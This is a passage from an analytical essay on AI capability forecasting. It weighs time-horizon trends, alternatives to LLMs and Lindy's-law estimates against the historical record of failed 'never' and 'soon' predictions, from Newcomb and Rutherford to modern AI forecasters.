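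Electricity sets a similar limit. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, predicted that the first one-gigawatt data-centre campuses for a single AI company would be finished in 2026. A thousand times that power would be about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. More efficient chips can do more computation with the same power, but factories have to make those chips, and utilities need years to build power stations.

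Unlike the moon landings, AI earns money, so investors may pay for much more growth than taxpayers did. A limit on one input also doesn't stop progress if developers find another input. In March 2025, Carlini thought spending more on larger models might no longer work, because GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests. Horizons still grew more than tenfold over the following year, largely, it seems, because developers put more computation into reinforcement learning.

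That source of growth may be temporary. Developers can increase the computation spent on reinforcement learning much faster than their total until it takes up a large part of that total, and then only about as fast. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, therefore forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year to nearer the old pace of about threefold. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the whole effect might be a single jump that brings the older trend forward by less than a year. Faisal's figure of 3.6 months means that METR had not seen the slowdown by November 2026. But because the forecast depends on reinforcement learning's share of computation, anyone who can see how developers divide their computation can check it before growth slows.

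AI may now be an important input to AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for over two months and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called this figure very uncertain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam reports, think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

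This disagreement affects how long we should expect the trend to last. If money explains most of the acceleration, progress should slow when spending grows more slowly. If AI's own work explains most of it, progress could continue for some time after spending levels off, because better models help to build their successors. Outsiders can't settle the question yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data to another twelve months of progress, but said it had little confidence in that judgment and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review.

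## If the current approach is limited, how long until another one?

Even if LLMs have a lasting limit, another approach might soon provide a capability beyond it. Researchers would have to find that approach and then develop it until it works well. The best-known critics of LLMs already have proposals, so some of this work may have begun.

### What the critics would build instead

LeCun thinks LLMs lack an understanding of the physical world. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said in October that LLMs do well on predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but most information in the real world is far less predictable. He pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The teenager starts with 16 years of learning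 how objects move, and LeCun wants machines to acquire this background first too.

He left Meta to work on it at his own start-up, AMI Labs, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). The company is building world models, which predict what will happen next, especially after an action. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token, but no system can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts a summary of the next scene. Let *x* be what the system sees now, *a* an action, and *y* what it sees afterwards. One network, *E*, turns each scene into a list of numbers, and another, *P*, predicts the later list from the earlier one and the action. Training reduces the distance

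‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The summary can leave out how each leaf on a tree moves but keep the position of the car in front. To choose an action, the system tries several in its model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. *E* could reduce the distance to zero by giving every scene the same summary, so developers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

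Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is an early version of LeCun's alternative to LLMs. It learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple tasks such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. That is far from what a 10-year-old can do. V-JEPA 2 still uses transformers, the standard architecture for LLMs, but differs in what it learns to predict.

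Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to learning by imitation. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that LLMs learn what people would say, whereas an intelligent system has to find out what happens when it acts. He proposes an agent that never stops learning. At each moment it receives an observation and a reward, then updates its way of acting, its estimate of future rewards and its model of the world. The Alberta Plan, which he published with two colleagues in 2022, sets out twelve steps towards building one. Developers now train LLMs with rewards too, which makes them more like Sutton's agent, but they normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it.

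Byrnes also puts reinforcement learning at the centre, and he takes the human brain as his guide. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he says that the brain's networks are not "deep" in the way today's artificial ones are, and he thinks the first transformative AI will probably not use deep neural networks. He knows of no other full-time researcher on AI risk who considers this the most likely outcome. He keeps many of his reasons private because, if they are right, they could help someone build the system sooner, so other people have little to check.

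In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) calls for "genuinely new ideas" but accepts that scaling may be part of the solution. He has long favoured hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and variables. A hybrid could answer the question about trophies by storing the number of trophies in a variable and adding to it. LLMs that write and run programs already do something like this. If Marcus is right about what is missing, the next approach could look more like an extension of the present one than a replacement.

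The four critics disagree about what LLMs lack, so they can't all be right about the main obstacle. None of them claims that AI will never acquire what LLMs lack, which matters to anyone who cites all four as evidence against LLMs.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

Many other researchers share their doubts about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). Of those who answered the relevant question, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

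The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and 53 per cent were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 per cent (roughly 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31 per cent (roughly 150) chose robots and other AI with a body. The 76 per cent may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people, and those who chose to answer questions about AGI may have had unusual views on it.

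Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as the opinion of 475 researchers about scaling up LLMs. Replacing "current AI approaches" with LLMs matters little, because anyone who expects scaling to fail for every current approach also expects it to fail for LLMs. Calling them a "dead end" changes the meaning more, because a researcher can think that scaling alone won't be enough and still expect a modified LLM to succeed. Fortune (2025) kept closer to the original wording but presented the result as apparent support for LeCun, who expects a much larger change in approach.

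The survey also predates March 2025, when reasoning models had only just appeared. It's unclear whether respondents would have counted more reinforcement learning as "scaling up". The most important problem with concluding "not soon" is that the question was about the prospects of current approaches, not how long a new one would take. Someone who expected a breakthrough in 2028 could have given the same answer as someone who expected one in 2128.

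The rest of the report is not especially pessimistic. According to its chapter on AI with a body, researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks for human-level robots, and there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles. But the chapter also warns that a system cannot learn to act just by watching video. That is a problem for LeCun if he relies on video alone, though V-JEPA 2 also needed some recordings of a robot's actions.

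### Alexander's estimate

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tries to estimate how long a new approach would take. He lists the main discoveries that led to current LLMs, from the neural networks of the 1950s to chain of thought in 2024, and asks which is the latest one that AGI will also build on. LeCun would keep deep learning (training networks with many layers) but replace the LLM. On that view, AGI needs an advance about as large as the transformer, which was nine years old in 2026. A critic who rejects more of the current approach might think AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

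Alexander then applies Lindy's law, which gives a 25 per cent chance that the next such advance comes within a third of the time since the last one. A third of that time is three years for an advance like the transformer and just over five for one like deep learning. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive around 2030.

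The same rule also gives later dates, and it works for any discovery on his list:

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
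| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The rule that gives a 25 per cent chance of another advance like the transformer within three years also gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27. Alexander remarks that his three to five years are about as long as people who expect LLMs to succeed think AGI will take. But those people are usually giving a date by which they expect AGI. For example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). A 25 per cent chance is enough to support Alexander's main point that nobody should dismiss the risk, but it leaves a 75 per cent chance that the advance takes longer.

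The last row applies to Byrnes, who rejects deep networks and so would have to go back at least as far as 1967. The rule would then give him an even chance of waiting more than 59 years, yet his own median guess for AGI is only somewhat later than 2032. He can defend this guess because he thinks he knows roughly what to look for, and Lindy's law is for people who don't. The rule also treats a more radical departure as further away, although a radical idea may already be in a paper that few people have read.

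### A list of successes

Alexander made his list by working backwards from LLMs, so it contains only ideas that worked. It leaves out the expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from thousands of hand-written rules, which once looked like the future of AI. This selection bias doesn't change the fact that nine years have passed since the transformer, but it makes it too easy to assume that the next important advance will supply whatever is missing. If that advance had only a one-in-three chance of doing so, the 25 per cent chance of success within three years would fall to about 8 per cent, or slightly more allowing for a second advance in that time.

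Hindsight can also bias the estimate the other way, making the wait seem longer than it is. Few people in 2017 knew how important the transformer would become. The next advance on that scale may already have happened and only need development.

The gaps between the listed discoveries shrink from 43 years to two, but this apparent acceleration would look much less dramatic if the list included more of the older steps. For example, the list leaves out the spread of backpropagation in 1986, which falls in the 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010.

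Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown unusually fast and will soon have AI systems to help. He therefore regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. But the wait for a replacement for LLMs depends more on how many people are looking for one than on the size of the field. If a field grows from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 while the share exploring other approaches falls from 50 to 5 per cent, the number exploring them stays at 500.

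Marcus thinks something like this has happened. He says that investors put about half a trillion dollars into the premise that scaling would produce AGI, and that nearly all the companies took the same approach. AAAI observes that researchers are moving to companies partly because the companies have the hardware. An academic with a different idea may be unable to test it at a useful scale. LeCun found backers for AMI Labs, but he is one of the most famous people in the field.

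The remaining problems may also be harder. Marcus points out that companies demonstrated their reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, where they could generate large amounts of checked training data. Robots have to collect much of their data by moving things around. Companies have worked on driverless cars for well over a decade, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. More researchers can offset some of this difficulty, but nobody knows how much.

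### From discovery to a working system

ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander attributes most of the delay to scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat because they already own the computers. Byrnes goes further and thinks that, with better algorithms, the scale of GPT-4 or much less would be plenty. He estimates that the brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip developers use to train AI.

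Another common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁸ calculations per second, or about a thousand such chips. The difference hardly matters to a leading laboratory with hundreds of thousands of them, but a small group with an unusual idea could afford one chip and not a thousand. So if Byrnes is right, the concentration of money on LLMs is much less of an obstacle than Marcus fears. A few estimates are so high that no data centre could match the brain, and if they are correct, Alexander's argument fails too.

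Existing computers would also help V-JEPA 2 more than an agent of Sutton's kind, which has to act and wait for the result. The four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake for 16,000 hours. A single robot would need nearly two years to get that much experience, even if it ran nonstop. A thousand robots that pooled their experience could get it in 16 hours, unless they had to learn some things before they could start on others. Simulations can run faster than real time, but the robot may learn things that are true only in the simulation.

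Alexander also argues that companies would switch quickly. In his view, they have no reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works, but if it stopped working they would spend a few confused months trying out the proposals they already had, and progress would resume from where LLMs had stopped. The arrival of reasoning models partly supports him. OpenAI previewed the first in September 2024, and within about a year every leading developer had one. But the developers built these models from LLMs they already had. A new approach built from scratch may be worse than LLMs at almost everything for years, as multilayer networks were worse than their rivals at many tasks before 2012.

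There may also be no clear moment to switch. If Byrnes is right, LLMs will keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others. A company whose coding model gets better and earns more every few months has little reason to abandon it, even if the model will never learn to run a laboratory. And if companies avoid new approaches until scaling fails, as Alexander himself assumes, they will also have tested few of them by then.

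### Ten or twenty years, or not by 2032

Byrnes argues that ten or twenty years is more than enough time for researchers to invent a method that does not exist yet, refine it and scale it up. His evidence is that AI today is very different from what it was ten or twenty years ago. He says critics of LLMs can't be confident that researchers won't do this, but he doesn't predict that they will.

Some critics put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1 per cent. They argue that LLMs won't get there because they need far too many examples to learn and cope badly with new situations. They add that nobody knows what will replace LLMs or when, and that even if someone discovered the replacement tomorrow, getting from the first paper to AGI within seven years would be extremely unlikely. Their demanding definition of AGI requires a system to learn from as few examples as a person does and to be as reliable,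 adaptable and original in its ideas.

People who expect a long wait can cite predictions by critics of the current approach. LeCun said in 2024 that his plan would take at least a decade and probably much more, and Sutton gave only a 25 per cent chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. Some of the other evidence for a long wait is now out of date. In late 2025 the best systems scored under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but Claude Opus 5 had largely mastered it by July 2026.

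Byrnes answers the claim about seven years with an example. In 2018, training a language model on huge amounts of text was an idea in a few papers, and AI could not pass a school science test. Seven years later, LLMs were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. His opponents reply that this was a lot of progress but did not produce AGI, and that backpropagation is an equally good example. It was invented in 1970 and took about 40 years to reach its great success in 2012. Each side has picked an example that suits its case, but backpropagation seems less relevant now, because for much of that time computers were too slow to train large networks, and today's laboratories have computers that are fast enough.

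Under Lindy's law, the chance of having a new approach by a given date also depends heavily on how long it takes to develop. The next table gives the chance that researchers find and finish developing one by the end of 2032 or 2046, counting from the end of 2026. It assumes, generously, that the next advance is the right one.

| Development takes | Like the transformer, by 2032 | Like the transformer, by 2046 | Like deep learning, by 2032 | Like deep learning, by 2046 |
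|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 31% | 67% | 20% | 53% |
| 5 years | 10% | 63% | 6% | 48% |
| 10 years | 0% | 53% | 0% | 38% |

Development time greatly affects forecasts for 2032 but has fairly little effect on those for 2046. The forecasts of zero also assume nobody has found the approach yet. If LeCun or Sutton already had it in 2022, even ten years of development would end in 2032.

This makes 0.1 per cent very hard to defend. Suppose researchers have only a 10 per cent chance of already having the right approach or finding it within two years, and then only a 5 per cent chance of finishing in time. The product is 0.5 per cent, five times the supposed maximum, without counting any chance that LLMs succeed. Someone who thinks LLMs are limited and development is slow can reasonably conclude "probably not by 2032", but to be nearly certain, they would need to know how long unfamiliar research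 will take.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning there would be. Byrnes guesses that a new approach would take no more than two years to get from impressing people who now doubt it to reaching AGI, partly because he thinks it would need little computation. If the new approach requires robots with long experience of the physical world, as LeCun's and Sutton's proposals might, people would probably see the robots become competent at household jobs some years before they matched adults at everything.

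## How forecasts of "never" and "soon" have turned out

It is hard to tell from past forecasts whether pessimists or optimists about technology deserve more trust, because a forecast of "soon" fails once its deadline passes, while nothing short of a success can refute "never".

The mix of optimists and pessimists in a list of failed forecasts depends heavily on how the forecasts were selected. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects one forecast each from 23 people, and 22 of the forecasts were too optimistic. It includes only forecasts with deadlines that had passed by August 2026. Few people who say "never" give a deadline, so this rule excludes most pessimists. The one pessimist included is Dreyfus, who had argued that computers could not play competent chess and lost to a program in 1967. A list of refuted "nevers" has the opposite bias, since it leaves out every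 pessimist who hasn't been refuted yet.

A list of famous failed predictions also doesn't show how often forecasters are wrong. Twenty mistaken claims that some machine was impossible amount to an error rate of 100 per cent if scientists made only 20 such claims, but 1 per cent if they made 2,000. The famous failures are still worth studying for the reasoning behind them.

### Newcomb on flight

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his time, argued against flying machines in *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article in the September 1901 issue of McClure's Magazine. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so small machines have the advantage. Newcomb concluded that the first successful one would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought inventors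 would need a new metal or a new force to build one that could carry a man.

The scaling law is correct, but it gives no size at which flight becomes impossible. The lift of a wing is

*L* = ½ρ*v*²*SC*

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the speed, *S* is the wing area, and *C* is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. With eight times the weight and four times the area, the larger machine has to double *v*², so it must fly about 1.41 times as fast. Its drag is eight times as great, and power is drag multiplied by speed, so it needs about 11.3 times the power. That is 41 per cent more power per kilogram, which a lighter engine can supply.

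Newcomb also had the wrong idea of a wing. He wished for a metal that could form a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. The Wright brothers instead stretched cloth over a wooden frame and braced it with wire. Their aeroplane had about 47 square metres of wing and weighed about 275 kilograms without its pilot.

In October 1903 Newcomb also argued that an aeroplane could not land safely, because only speed holds it up and once it stops it falls "a dead mass" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). But a pilot can keep up enough speed while gliding down and stop after touching the ground. Otto Lilienthal had landed safely from nearly all of his some 2,000 glides in the 1890s. The Wrights flew eight weeks after Newcomb's article appeared.

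Newcomb was less dogmatic than people who quote him often make him sound. In a sentence from the same article, quoted by Today in Science History, he thinks it "quite likely" that the twentieth century will find natural forces that let people fly between continents. His "never" applied to known materials and known forces. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that an inventor could avoid the scaling law by changing the design, and agreed that the law covers only machines "on the same model". Yet he ended the same essay by calling the case against any practicable machine made from known substances as complete as a physical demonstration can be. He had shown that one design gets worse as it grows, but he claimed a limit for all designs. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled the claim in 1911, when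 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in an aeroplane built of ordinary materials.

Newcomb also argued from history that people had almost never solved a problem that had defeated their predecessors except by discovering a force those predecessors had not conceived of. This argument discounts improvements that fall short of a revolutionary discovery. Petrol engines, for example, had become much lighter over the previous 20 years without anyone discovering a new force.

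He had a stronger argument against the optimists of his day, who reasoned that nothing was impossible because people had already seen many wonders. He called this reasoning unsound when applied to "a wonder long sought and never found", and it is, even though the optimists turned out to be right about flying.

### Rutherford on atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk on changing one element into another. The Times reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) gives a longer passage, in which he explained that a proton fired at a nucleus might release far more energy than it carried, but that the process lost energy on average.

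The figures support him. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report of the meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described splitting lithium with protons of up to 700,000 electronvolts. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts, so roughly one proton in 25 would have to split a nucleus for the process to release as much energy as it used. Fewer than one in a million did, because nuclei repel protons and most protons lose their energy in the target before they can split a nucleus.

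Rutherford was right about proton beams, but the conclusion printed in both publications covered every way of transforming atoms. Nature's report also calls the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, "a very powerful weapon of research". A neutron has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, the reaction could keep itself going, and the poor yield of each proton would not matter. Starting from one neutron, 80 doublings would produce about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split every nucleus in half a kilogram of uranium.

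The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates Szilard's idea to 12 September 1933, the day he read about the talk in The Times. The date is less certain according to the BBC's *A Point of View*, because Szilard told the story in two versions. He knew of no element that would make the idea work. According to the blog Restricted Data, he applied for a patent in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei.

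According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard looked for a suitable element until 1938, when experiments on indium ruled out his last good candidate. He gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium. He cabled to reinstate the patent, and by March 1939 he and Walter Zinn had detected the neutrons that a chain reaction needs.

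Enrico Fermi's first response to Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Isidor Rabi asked why, he called it a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that people may die. Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction in December 1942.

Szilard's letter is a clearer example of arguing from failure than Rutherford's remark. Szilard had tested some elements, none had worked, and he stopped believing that any would. Rutherford may not have meant what he said, though his remark is one of the most quoted failed forecasts. Backreaction summarises an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy and played down the prospect because he feared a terrible weapon. This is hard to check.

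### Clarke's two failures

Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, discussed both men in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), where he distinguished two kinds of forecasting mistake. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), which reposts part of the book, shows that Clarke put Newcomb among the failures of nerve because earlier writers such as George Cayley and Octave Chanute had already set out the basic facts of aeronautics. A well-informed critic could therefore have caught Newcomb's mistake at the time. Rutherford's mistake was a failure of imagination, and such a critic could not have caught it in 1933 because nobody knew about fission yet.

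Clarke also proposed a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. His evidence was a collection of scientists who had been wrong. In the opening chapter, reposted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), he writes that it is instructive to see where other prophets succeeded and "even more instructive to see where they have failed". Studying failures helps identify faulty reasoning, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely a scientist is to be wrong when he calls something impossible.

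### Claims of impossibility that held

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine solutions to four problems: squaring the circle, trisecting an angle, doubling a cube, and perpetual motion. It has been right about all four for 250 years, but in 1775 nobody had proved that the three geometrical problems were insoluble with ruler and compasses. Pierre Wantzel did so for the angle and the cube in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann for the circle in 1882. These proofs apply only to an unmarked ruler and compasses, and anyone can trisect an angle if the ruler has two marks on it.

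Physicists completed the case against perpetual motion in the 1840s, when they established that energy is conserved. A perpetual-motion machine returns to its original state after each cycle, so it contains the same energy as before. If it had done work *W* without taking in energy, it would contain *W* less, so *W* must be zero. The argument doesn't depend on how the machine is built, so it also covers designs that nobody has thought of.

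The Academy was right before these proofs existed, which supports drawing conclusions from failure. Inventors had tried for centuries to build perpetual-motion machines with weights, water and magnets, and the mechanics of the time already ruled out many of the designs. Failures of many different approaches are much better evidence that something is impossible than repeated failures of one approach.

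Newcomb himself made an impossibility claim that has held. In *Side-lights on Astronomy*, he dismisses the idea of a balloon made by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell, because no known substance would withstand the pressure outside. For a plain spherical shell, a short calculation supports him. The shell floats only if its thickness *h*, as a fraction of its radius *R*, is at most a third of the density of air divided by the density of the material. The pressure at which it buckles is about

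1.2 × *E* × (*h*/*R*)²

where *E* is the stiffness of the material. A steel shell thin enough to float buckles at less than 1 per cent of atmospheric pressure, and a diamond one at about a fifth. Since only the ratio *h*/*R* matters, a larger or smaller balloon would do no better. Newcomb's case against the aeroplane had no threshold of this kind. A more elaborate shell with a honeycomb inside might still work, but nobody has built one.

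### AI forecasts that were too pessimistic

Marcus's tests of GPT-2 are a mild example. GPT-3 answered most of his questions correctly, but that did not refute his claim of a lasting weakness. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 in 2020 and published all their prompts, with about as many successes as failures. Readers could see how the failures had been chosen, which they rarely can when someone posts a model's silliest answer. Carlini has a different objection to such posts, which is that nobody should judge a tool by the job it does worst.

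In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a machine trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, even if the machine were "GPT-5000". He believed that no text in the world explains this. ChatGPT came out that November and could say what happens to the object. Its training text came almost entirely from before the interview, so it had not simply picked up his example. His premise about text was wrong. Few people write down the rule, but many write about trays, trolleys and spilled drinks, and a model can work out a good deal from those. His broader view that LLMs understand the physical world poorly could still be correct, since a model may answer this question and fail on a less familiar one.

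In June 2022, Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years an image generator would be able to draw scenes with several specified elements, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. They agreed on five prompts, and for at least three of them the model had to get every detail right in at least one of ten pictures. Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won with Google's Imagen. The pictures showed robots instead of humans because Google did not let Imagen draw people, and he withdrew the claim after readers objected. GPT-4o met the terms in 2025, before the deadline.

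The terms were easier than they look, because a model could meet them while getting four pictures in five wrong. If each picture has a 0.2 probability of being right, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The model would then succeed on at least three prompts out of five about 99 per cent of the time. The bet was therefore a good test of whether image generators could ever combine the elements correctly, but not of whether they could do so reliably.

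Ed Zitron, a writer and popular critic of AI companies, has made many forecasts. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu reviewed a sample of them and found them generally wrong. For example, Zitron said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that someone should have lost their job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million.

Luu's list is more careful than most of its kind. A Reddit user had already published a list of Zitron's failures, but Luu worried that it might contain only the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT to find forecasts without favouring right or wrong ones, read the original posts, and dropped any forecast that could hardly fail. The Reddit list had included a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse, but Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. A critic's bad record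 is a reason to discount that critic, but hardly a reason to discount LeCun or Byrnes, who argue from different premises.

### AI forecasts that were too optimistic

These are some of the best-known forecasts that came too early:

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
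| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | Did not happen by 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | Did not happen by 1978 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025 |
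| Elon Musk | 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It had none |

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years later than forecast. A sceptic who concluded in 1968 that computers would never do so would also have been wrong.

Minsky's forecast comes from a magazine article, and Keenable notes that he later disputed the quotation. People still repeat it, Carlini among them.

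Hinton thought that AI would soon read medical images better than people do, and concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so even perfect image reading would not have covered the whole job. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis and was wrong about the timing.

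A more recent forecast failed in a similar way. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, reports that this did not happen. Agents had become good at programming but struggled with some other work, where the skill had been expected to carry over. ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Altman's forecast is hard to refute outright because he wrote only that agents "may" do this, though others in the industry were less guarded.

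Newport concludes that people should ignore what AI might do and react to what it can do now. That would work if they could react quickly, but training a radiologist takes over a decade. A medical school that ignores forecasts is in effect assuming that nothing will change in that time.

### What larger samples show

A study of forecasts is more informative if it includes those that succeeded, those that failed and those still open. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 forecasts of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years. If people in 1960, 1985 and 2010 all say "in about 20 years", they are probably not estimating how long it will actually take.

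Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts closely resembled other people's, and that current forecasts resembled ones that had already failed. The research group AI Impacts later found a spreadsheet error affecting these comparisons, and correcting it makes the groups look less alike. The comparison with failed forecasts has another weakness, because only forecasts for dates before 2012 could have failed by then.

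Combining many experts' forecasts does not make them reliable. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be fairly close because occupations consist of tasks. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before.

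Test scores are easier to forecast and quicker to check, and experts have mostly been too pessimistic about them. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores a year ahead, with prizes for accuracy. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 per cent, and it reached 50.3 per cent. They were slightly too optimistic, however, about how quickly image classifiers would become harder to fool.

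The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in a larger group. In 2022 it collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The next table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI went on to achieve by mid-2025. In the table, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

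| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Anyone who underestimated how fast LLMs would improve would get all four wrong, so these are hardly separate mistakes. The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than actually occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Together with the forecasts about radiologists and robotaxis, the results suggest that people have underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how fast whole jobs would change. The evidence about jobs is weaker, since it comes mostly from famous failures.

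The result of any such study also depends on who grades the forecasts. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil put the accuracy of his predictions at 86 per cent, but Luu checked the same predictions and got 7 per cent.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own forecasts less generously. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superhuman ability by the end of 2027. After one year, it found that most of its qualitative forecasts were on track, but that measurable quantities had advanced at about two-thirds of the forecast speed. At that rate, an event forecast for October 2027, 30 months after publication, would take 45 months and arrive in January 2029. One year is a short test, and progress could speed up or slow down, but so far the error is far smaller than Simon's or Minsky's.

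### Naming the line in advance

Carlini proposes that sceptics name in advance something LLMs will never do. This avoids most of these problems, because nobody can choose the example after seeing the result. His suggestions include learning a board game just by reading the rules, and producing anything better than the best of their training data. In March 2025, he thought both predictions were already partly wrong. For instance, models trained on chess games between weak players had learned to play better than any of those players.

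Of the proposed limits on LLMs, Carlini found it hardest to dismiss the claim that they cannot generate new knowledge. But most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem, so he could not say exactly what would count as new knowledge. A proposed limit is useful only if both sides would agree on when a model has passed it. Carlini offered to write a paper with anyone who could list tasks that people find trivial and future models would still fail. He put the chance that the models would succeed within a year or two at about 70 per cent.

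He also set a test for optimists, saying he would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one.

One current claim that needs such a line comes from Marcus. He told Newport that the LLMs behind today's agents would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised, which was an agent that can take on projects as an employee does. He and an optimist might agree on terms like these:

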